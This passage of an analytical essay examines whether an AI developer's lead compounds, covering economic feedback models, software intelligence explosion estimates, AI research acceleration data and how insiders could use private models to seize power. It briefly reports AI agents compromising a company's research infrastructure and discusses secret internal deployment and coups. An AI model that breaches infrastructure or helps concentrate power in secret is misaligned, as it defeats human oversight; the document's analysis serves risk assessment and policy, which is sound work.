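| Bostrom | Essential, because it makes the gap explode after the crossover | Assumed, since a superintelligence would be good at almost everything | Secondary: an AI has no employees for rivals to bribe | Important, because distant followers may be unable to copy |
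| Kokotajlo | Helpful, but left out of the basic model | Assumed, by analogy with a country ahead in all its technology | Not needed, though a small project leaks less | Essential, because private discoveries accumulate |
| Davidson and colleagues | One of several routes to exclusive access | Essential, because a coup combines planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons | Essential, because AI does work that people might refuse to do | Helpful, through chips, lobbying and sabotage |

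Evidence that AI gets harder to improve as it advances would weaken Bostrom's argument the most. Kokotajlo's argument could still hold if progress sped up for everyone and the leader kept its secrets. The risk that Davidson and colleagues describe requires neither a fast takeoff nor a single leading company, although both would increase it. Their argument from exclusive access does depend on the plotters' opponents having worse AI, so it would lose most of its force if legislators, courts and independent auditors could use the same models at the same time.

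## The view that a lead fades or compounds depending on feedback

Copying, trade and slow adoption tend to close the gap between a leader and a follower, while self-improvement and hoarding tend to widen it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, models these forces together and works out when the gap widens.

Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a regime in which economic feedback widens a lead until the follower can no longer contest it. The term echoes Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" but concerns resources, and Sytsma takes no position on whether a much richer leader could coerce anyone. Such an advantage doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability.

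In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Many people took this as a sign that AI leads fade. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter article with the same title as the report, Sytsma replies that a follower can catch up in model quality and still fall behind in how widely it uses its models and how much hardware it has.

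### The four gaps

Sytsma's leader and follower are economic blocs, such as countries or alliances. The model tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how capable their AI is.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much work their economies give to AI.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity they have to run it.
- The capital gap is the difference in everything else production needs, such as factories and machines.

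Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the underlying ratio. If the leader's AI was twice as good as the follower's, doubling the gap makes it four times as good.

The technology, deployment and capital gaps together determine the income gap. If investment responds quickly to new opportunities, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If it responds slowly, 70 percent of that total appears at once and the rest follows as the leader builds up capital. Slow investment delays the income gap but can't stop a technology gap that is already growing.

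Once the leader's initial head start is over, these rules give the yearly change in each of the other three gaps:

- Change in the technology gap = technology term × technology gap + learning × deployment gap
- Change in the deployment gap = pull × technology gap + deployment term × deployment gap − bottleneck penalty
- Change in the hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap + hardware term × hardware gap

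| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Technology term | Whether a technology lead fades by itself (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Deployment term | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| Hardware term | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| Learning | How much wider use of AI improves the AI | 0 to 1 |
| Pull | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
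| Reinvestment | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| Bottleneck | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A technology term of −0.14 halves a technology gap in about five years, and a term of zero leaves the gap unchanged. The bottleneck penalty applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, in which case the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

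### How a lead can compound

If the technology term is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than copying erodes the lead. Sytsma calls this route an intelligence explosion. If the leader's AI starts out 10 percent better than the follower's and there is no other feedback, then after five years it is 17 percent better with a technology term of 0.1, and 3.2 times as good with a term of 0.5.

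A deployment flywheel can widen a lead even when the technology lead would shrink on its own. People use better AI more (pull), and their use produces data and experience that improve the AI further (learning). The lead grows if pull times learning exceeds the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment leads decay. Pull and learning are multiplied because the feedback loop requires both, so there is no loop if either is zero.

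For example, suppose both leads decay at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the product of the two rates is 0.04. If learning and pull are both 0.4, their product is 0.16, so the leads grow and eventually double every three and a half years. If both are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leads shrink, but they take about seven years to halve, instead of three and a half without feedback.

The remaining way for a lead to compound is through reinvestment in hardware. A shortage of chips or electricity stops the leader from using AI as widely as it would like, but it also protects the lead. The leader has more income than the follower, so it can build more data centres, run more AI, learn more from it and earn more again. With fast investment, the lead grows if learning times reinvestment is larger than the technology decay rate times the net hardware decay rate (the hardware decay rate minus reinvestment).

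With decay rates of 0.2 again and reinvestment of 0.05, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.03. Learning of 0.4 times reinvestment gives 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the lead fades. Learning of 0.8 gives 0.04, so the lead grows, but the gaps take about 26 years to double. A lead can therefore compound by Sytsma's definition and still not double in 20 years.

### What the simulations found

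Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Each run simulated 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Half the runs used fast investment and half used slow.

| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold (fast / slow investment) |
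|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

A leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than a follower for 20 years to become 100 times as rich, if both start equally rich. The gap reached 100-fold in roughly half the runs. In the runs that diverged but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's at the end. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on how many leads faded.

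Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive technology term, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the other 82, and a pure deployment flywheel drove two. The runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, though a few took only three, according to Sytsma's article. The median for the other 82 was about 14.5 years.

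Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response, full-stack denial, combines export controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's AI progress and hardware construction. The strongest version kept the lead below 100-fold until year 20 in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it. In the runs with self-reinforcing technology where the lead still reached 100-fold, this response delayed that point by an average of 1.3 years.

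The other response, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. It did much worse. Even the strongest version prevented only 19 percent of the 100-fold gaps that arose without self-reinforcing technology and fewer than 1 percent of those that arose with it.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting strongly. The evidence for this is best when technology is self-reinforcing. Strong denial worked in about a quarter of those cases if the follower began early, and in far fewer if it waited. In the other runs, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, so a follower lost little by waiting a while.

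### How far to trust the percentages

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. The range for the technology term matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of random draws are positive. In this model, a lead with a positive technology term never fades, so most runs diverged because of that range.

Of 4,000 evenly distributed draws, about 2,500 should have a positive technology term and 1,500 a negative one. This implies that about 78 percent of the positive runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the negative runs. In more than half of the negative runs, the lead faded. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcing technology at 20 percent would expect a 100-fold gap about 20 percent of the time instead of 51 percent.

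The upper end of the range has a weak basis. The lower end comes from studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value, typically about 15 percent a year. For the upper end, Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make AI software improve about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress counts towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. Studies of past AI progress give the first assumption some support, but the second is a guess. The result is also an amount added to the gap each year, whereas the technology term multiplies the gap's current size. The two agree only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

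The 96 percent figure also partly reflects how Sytsma sorted the runs. Every run with a positive technology term counts as an intelligence explosion, even if learning or reinvestment contributed a lot to the outcome. The count of only two pure flywheel runs in 4,000, on the other hand, understates the flywheel. Sytsma partly attributes their rarity to the narrow conditions a flywheel needs, but the basic condition is easy to meet in these ranges. Learning times pull must exceed the product of the two decay rates, which is at most 0.108, and about two thirds of random draws for learning and pull exceed that maximum. Sytsma also gives a better explanation, which is that deployment soon outgrows the available hardware, after which the run counts as reinvestment. A leader with plenty of spare hardware could have a much stronger flywheel than the count implies.

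The finding about head starts follows from the equations, which are linear except for the switch when hardware runs short. Doubling every initial gap therefore doubles all the later ones without changing whether they grow or shrink. This means the model can't represent a threshold like Bostrom's crossover, where being first to reach a certain level changes what happens next. If such thresholds exist, a longer head start could determine whether a lead compounds.

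Much of the 12 percent result also follows from the model's assumptions. Strong denial lowers the technology term by only 0.06, so a run that starts with a term of 0.30 continues with 0.24, and the lead keeps compounding. If the positive terms were spread evenly between 0 and 0.50, denial would turn exactly 12 percent of them negative. That match may be partly a coincidence, because runs that reach a 100-fold gap tend to have higher terms, and a delay past year 20 also counts as prevention. But the result mostly shows that a small change to a strong feedback has a small effect. It doesn't show that governments have no stronger measures.

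The equations also put no limit on how large a lead can grow. With a term of 0.5, a 10 percent technology lead would grow to more than a millionfold in ten years. Sytsma notes that if followers copied harder as they fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a large but finite gap. That assumption seems more realistic, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy.

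A decisive economic advantage is defined as one that the follower's feasible policies can't reverse, but in the simulations Sytsma identifies it from the equations before the follower has responded. Strong denial then prevented 93 percent of the extreme outcomes that didn't involve self-reinforcing technology. If strong denial is feasible, most of those leads were not decisive by that definition.

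### From economic blocs to insiders

The model contains no people, companies or governments, so none of its four gaps would change if an AI company's chief executive took control of the leading bloc's government. The model's follower is also a foreign rival, while many insiders would first face obstacles at home. A government can inspect or shut down a company on its own territory, which a foreign rival can't do, so the weak results for denial are a poor guide to whether domestic regulators could stop an insider.

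The time scale also differs. Even at the fastest decay rate Sytsma allows for technology, 0.30, a lead takes more than two years to halve. Anthropic's staff had a 15-week lead over the public with Mythos Preview, and a coup can take days. A lead that counts as fading in the model could therefore last long enough for an insider to use it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that rapid progress might give political elites a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. They would not need a 100-fold income gap to do this.

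Whether a growing lead is useful to insiders also depends on what they want to do with it, which Sytsma's single technology gap doesn't capture. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, both of whom benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually disappears on measures of performance that have a maximum, such as accuracy on a fixed set of tasks, but usually persists on measures that don't, such as the length of the task an AI can complete. An insider who needs AI to find flaws in one particular program might therefore lose the advantage once cheaper models can find them all, while one who needs to out-plan a capable opponent might keep it.

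Sytsma's distinction between feedback loops carries over, because some loops need far more help from outsiders than others, and hardware reinvestment needs a lot. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a single AI firm can use growing revenue to buy more chips and data, and consider it self-evident that this is already happening. But they note that outside investment funds most of AI companies' spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing while its customers can leave at any time. Investors, cloud suppliers and customers could all interrupt such a company's growth, and few of them would have a reason to support an insider's private plans.

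A deployment flywheel needs users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a developer that logs millions of real conversations with its chatbot, selects useful examples and trains the next version on them. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the same process for competing AI firms and finds a threshold similar to Sytsma's. If firms learn a lot from usage data and the data stays useful for long enough, one firm's small advantage grows into a monopoly. Otherwise, several firms coexist.

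That paper argues that the industry is moving towards monopoly because training now relies more on user feedback and AI-generated data. This is a prediction from theory, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would soon match Mythos Preview. A company also has to give the public access to its AI before it can use public feedback to improve it. Doing so might widen the company's lead over rivals, but it narrows the gap between its own staff and everyone else until the staff have a better, unreleased model.

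Self-reinforcing technology depends least on outsiders once a company has enough chips, because the company can use a model to build its successor without selling the original model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies have strong incentives to use their most capable systems this way, including systems they consider too risky to release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could let a company accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

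This makes Sytsma's trigger for intervention unsuitable for insiders. The follower in the simulations acts when it sees a fivefold income gap, but a company that improves its AI in private may not earn more from it until much later. Regulators would need to watch how much AI research the company's models do and how much that work speeds up progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capability has recently raised research productivity by at most 9 percent, and that each point would need to raise it by about 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

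## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement enough to widen a lead

An unreleased AI model is unusual because its owner can keep it private and also use it to develop the next one. Ciphers and atomic bombs could be kept secret too, but they couldn't design their successors. The fission bomb became the trigger for the fusion bomb, but physicists still had to work out how to use it that way. Engineers do use computers to design faster chips, but companies sell computers, so a rival can buy the same help. How much a private model widens a lead depends on how much it helps with development and how soon the follower has similar help.

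### When progress accelerates

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider AI that can do every task in AI research. They assume the stock of chips stays fixed, so all progress has to come from software, meaning algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more effort.

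The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work done so far). Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

Suppose the field has done 100 units of work so far. If r is 1, doubling efficiency takes another 100 units and the next doubling takes 200. The AI researchers work twice as fast after the first doubling, so both doublings take the same time. If r is 2, the doublings take 41 and 59 units, and the second takes about 70 percent as long as the first. If r is 0.5, they take 300 and 1,200 units, and the second takes twice as long as the first, even though the researchers are faster.

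Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. They cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis of the cost of running models gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, but that figure partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on about 6 months. They measure research effort by the number of human researchers and find that it probably grew more slowly than efficiency, which would put r above 1.

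A simple comparison with the number of researchers overstates their contribution to progress, because AI companies were also adding chips for experiments during those years. A software intelligence explosion would have to do without those extra chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjust for this and for AI researchers getting smarter over time. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and think there is about a 60 percent chance that it is above 1.

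### How much progress, and how fast

Davidson and Houlden use r in a model of what happens after a company fully automates its AI research. They imagine the company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The model depends mainly on three quantities.

| Quantity | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers, a list of likely gains and a simple economic model |
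| Doublings of software per doubling of effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in research effort and software efficiency, with adjustments |
| Distance to the limit of what software can do | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate | Comparison with how efficiently humans learn, and a fair amount of guesswork |

Davidson and Houlden drew random values from these ranges and ran simulations. In about 60 percent of them, three or more years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20 percent, ten or more years did. A year of progress means what software and additional chips together recently delivered in a year. They assume that software supplied half of this, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one.

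The initial speed-up explains most of these two results. The model draws it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 60 percent of the draws are above 6 and about 17 percent are above 20, the speed needed for ten years of progress in one. Those figures almost match the published ones, so a model in which software jumped to a new speed and stayed there would give nearly the same one-year results. The feedback loop matters more in the fastest cases. The initial speed-up alone would fit three years of progress into four months in only about 21 percent of the simulations, roughly half of Davidson's 40 percent.

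At the median r, the loop accelerates progress fairly slowly. In the model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is smaller when parallel researchers add less to one another's work or run short of experiments. If p is 0.5, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling take about 6 percent less time than the last. Three years of progress is about ten doublings, so by the end a doubling takes a little over half as long as it did at the start. With an r of 3.6, each doubling takes 22 percent less time than the last, while with an r of 0.4 it takes 68 percent more.

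Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, though Sytsma's model of economic blocs relies on such estimates. They also assume that nobody pauses the research to check that it is safe or legal, an assumption that already looks doubtful. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure.

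But such pauses don't necessarily slow a whole company. In August, new security rules cut the computing power OpenAI's researchers used for experiments on Astra-class models by 59 percent in a week. They used more for experiments on other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

### The limit set by chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can only run so many experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that more thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking and experiments matter equally, 100 times as much thinking produces 10 times as much research. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, more thinking adds nothing once all the chips are busy.

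Davidson and Houlden mention a 2025 article by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubted that a software intelligence explosion could improve algorithms more than about tenfold. That gain equals about one year of progress at the recent rate, whereas Davidson and Houlden allow for 6 to 16 years of such progress before software reaches its limit.

Another obstacle is that each new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also make experiments and training runs quicker. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the software progress goes into shortening training, and their main conclusion still held. The reply is reasonable, but experiments that need less compute help only if results from small models still hold for large ones.

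### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer chips, so an AI with good judgement could partly overcome the shortage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one in every trial, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. This separated the model's judgement from its programming skill. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

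The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, however, doubled every 14.6 months throughout both periods.

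If efficiency doubles every three months, a company that is 15 weeks ahead of the public, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview, can get roughly 2.2 times as much from each hour of experiments as a rival with the same chips and the best public model. The rival catches up when the company releases the model, so the advantage lasts only if the company already has a better one.

Real AI research may not follow the trend. The test problems were easy to score and needed only one chip, while leading companies use huge numbers of chips in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method in four of the problems, because real research often lacks a clear score. This roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tried, although four problems were too few for a statistically significant result.

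They also looked for original ideas in 540 final submissions by AI models and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. None had a component new to the research literature. However, none of the human experts' final submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that AI is less original than people. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent and test something new.

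Evidence of a human advantage is stronger for choosing what to work on, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experienced researchers had judged. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

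*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models were fairly good at identifying the directions a field was taking but much worse at proposing the specific approaches its researchers went on to use. This comparison measures how closely AI resembles human researchers, so a model with good but unusual ideas would also get a low score.

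Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress could not yet keep accelerating by itself, but they did not account for the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn include this factor, they find that progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, though only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people.

If a third of spending still goes to people, the result holds only in the upper half of that range. If experiments also take more than about 30 percent, it doesn't hold anywhere in the range. A small remaining role for people could therefore greatly affect the result.

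### How much AI was helping in 2026

People still had a large role in research at OpenAI in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

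According to OpenAI's September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

These success rates probably overstate how much of AI research the agents could do. They cover tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, and the September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI also warned that as agents take over the easier work, the tasks they can't do will become the main bottleneck. If AI can't do half of a researcher's work, then doing the other half instantly would only double the researcher's output.

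The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

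The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions are also a small example of hoarding, since knowing what speeds up AI research is valuable in itself.

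Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the work of its researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
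2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't increase, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary increase may be about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But in the calculation, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress because of other limits. A leader whose staff work ten times as fast would therefore pull ahead of an unassisted follower much more slowly than the productivity figure suggests.

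*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum post, gives a reason to doubt METR's result. The post points out that in OpenAI's November charts, researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, it should have a clear effect at OpenAI too.

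This is what a shortage of chips would look like, and it makes the doubling at Anthropic less certain. But a count of experiments doesn't measure how useful they were, and researchers with better AI might learn more from the same number.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Participants from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. More data might not settle the disagreement, because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works and the same new evidence could fit both views.

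They did broadly agree that an intelligence explosion was possible, and Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen in secret inside a company.

### When faster progress widens the gap

Even a large speed-up doesn't by itself show that a lead will grow, because the follower may speed up too. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both companies start at the same pace. A company's pace triples when its AI becomes good enough at research. The table starts when the leader reaches this threshold and measures progress from that point in years of work at the old pace.

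| Months after the leader reaches the threshold | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For the first six months, only the leader progresses at the faster pace, and the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.5 years of progress. The follower then reaches the threshold and speeds up too, so the gap stops growing. After a year, the leader has made three years of progress and reaches a ceiling beyond which software can't improve. The follower catches up six months later.

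The leader stays six months ahead until it reaches the ceiling, but the capability gap grows because the leader achieves more in six months than it used to. As in Bostrom's illustration, the gap would keep growing if progress kept accelerating, even if both companies had self-improving AI.

Davidson and Houlden's estimates would give a larger gap. Their median initial speed-up makes software progress eight times as fast, or about four times the old overall pace. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth two years of progress at the old pace. Even if the ceiling is only six such years away, the low end of their range, the leader takes 18 months to reach it and is two years ahead for the last 12. An r well above 1 would widen the gap further before then, while an r below 1 would start to narrow it.

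The leader can also reduce the gap by selling its model. If it does this 15 weeks after reaching the threshold, and the follower immediately uses the model to triple its own pace, the gap stops growing at about 1.1 years instead of 1.5. This estimate may overstate the follower's benefit, because the leader knows its own model better and can restrict what customers do with it.

A low ceiling would limit the gap more. If Erdil and Barnett are right that software has only about one year of progress left in it, a leader moving at three times the old pace reaches the ceiling in four months. The gap peaks at just under 1.2 years, and the follower closes it by the tenth month. Even then, the two companies would be equal only in software. If the leader had more chips, it could still train larger models and run more copies of them.

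## Measuring a lead in work done instead of months

Kokotajlo later realized that in his 2019 argument he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has hoarded and the follower lacks. The other is the leader's head start in months or years. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times as fast, ideas that would have kept a leader three years ahead keep it less than four months ahead.

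### Two cars on a ramp

In Kokotajlo's corrected toy model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use, both public ideas and its own private ones. The 2019 version left out this feedback.

If all projects hoard everything, the leader and the follower are like two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp. A car that enters three seconds later stays three seconds behind, while the distance between them grows.

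But suppose the leader finds only 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. Kokotajlo compares these discoveries to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The front car gains a little distance, but both cars are soon going so fast that the one behind covers the gap in much less than three seconds. He concludes that such a project would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead during the takeoff as to turn a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

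When progress accelerates, a lead of a given number of months becomes a larger gap in technology, but a given stock of private ideas provides a shorter lead. If technology doubles every year, a leader six months ahead has technology 1.41 times as good as the follower's. If it doubles ten times a year, the same six months makes the leader's technology 32 times as good. But a stock of 100 private ideas is a one-year lead when the field finds 100 ideas a year, and only a five-week lead when it finds 1,000.

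On their own, these effects cancel out. Suppose it takes 100 ideas to make the technology twice as good. A leader with 100 private ideas then has technology twice as good as the follower's at either pace. For its technology to be 32 times as good, the leader needs to be 500 ideas ahead.

The leader's advantage therefore grows only if its hoard of secret ideas grows. If the hoard grows as fast as the pace of discovery, the calendar lead stays the same and each month of it represents more progress. If most progress is public, or the leader's secrets leak, the hoard grows more slowly and the calendar lead shrinks, but the leader can still gain. For example, if each 100 secret ideas doubles the leader's advantage, and the pace rises tenfold while the hoard grows from 100 ideas to 500, the calendar lead falls from a year to six months, but the leader goes from twice as good as the follower to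 32 times as good.

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate others might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time. He agreed that a model based on ideas would probably be better. Such a model would make his mistake less damaging to the argument, although the leader would still have to keep adding to its hoard of ideas.

### Why a 30 percent share might be enough

In his revised view, Kokotajlo still considers a decisive lead plausible if research is concentrated enough. He thinks it would probably be enough for one company to do 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

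Simple arithmetic shows why the share matters so much. Suppose the leader and the follower start level, the field advances at a steady, fast pace for three years, and both companies keep all their findings secret. The last column gives the speed-up at which the resulting lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, Kokotajlo's original standard for a decisive lead.

| Leader's share of discoveries | Follower's share | Public share | Calendar lead after three years | Speed-up needed |
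|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 4 months | 90 times |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 15 months | 23 times |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 5 months | 70 times |

The calendar leads in the table don't depend on how fast the field moves, because a faster pace increases the leader's hoard and the follower's speed in the same proportion. Acceleration shrinks a lead that a company built beforehand, but not one it builds while progress is already fast.

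The size of a lead depends almost as much on the follower's private research as on the leader's. A company that does 30 percent of the research has a large lead over rivals that depend on public ideas, but only a modest one over a rival that does 20 percent. Today's leading AI companies look more like the last row of the table, since several of them do a lot of private research.

### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

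In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI developers need to slow down enough to build the technology safely. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right in terms of calendar time, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

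The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, measured the delay by its effect on progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks finding better methods and use them in the run that starts in January. In Kokotajlo's terms, the company keeps adding to its stock of ideas. The delay could still cost Anthropic six weeks of sales if customers are waiting for the new model, so calendar time remains a reasonable measure of commercial position.

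Keeping a finished model away from researchers has a much larger effect. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a rule that would make a company do its AI research with models that are several months old. The company would then be in roughly the position of a follower with the same staff and chips but older AI.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days as a legal requirement. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model to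 estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days.

Each day of waiting therefore becomes a delay of more than two days by the time of superintelligence, whereas each day of the pretraining delay becomes a delay of between one and two hours. This is partly because the wait applies to every new model, while the pretraining delay happened once. But the estimates suggest that an insider's research advantage comes mainly from access to a better model, and much less from when its training began.

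All these figures come from one family of models, which was recently wrong by a large margin. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's study of Anthropic that AI had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast by November. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration below 4 percent.

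### Counting AI labour-years

To measure how much an insider could get done before others catch up, it is more useful to count AI labour-years than months or ideas. One AI labour-year is AI work equal to what a skilled person would do in a year. The total is the number of AI copies, times their speed compared with a person, times the length of the lead in years.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a private model for three months, and each copy does ten times as much work per calendar year as a human worker, counting the work it does on nights and weekends. The copies do 100,000 × 10 × 0.25, or 250,000, labour-years of work. The Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 130,000 would have needed almost two years to do as much.

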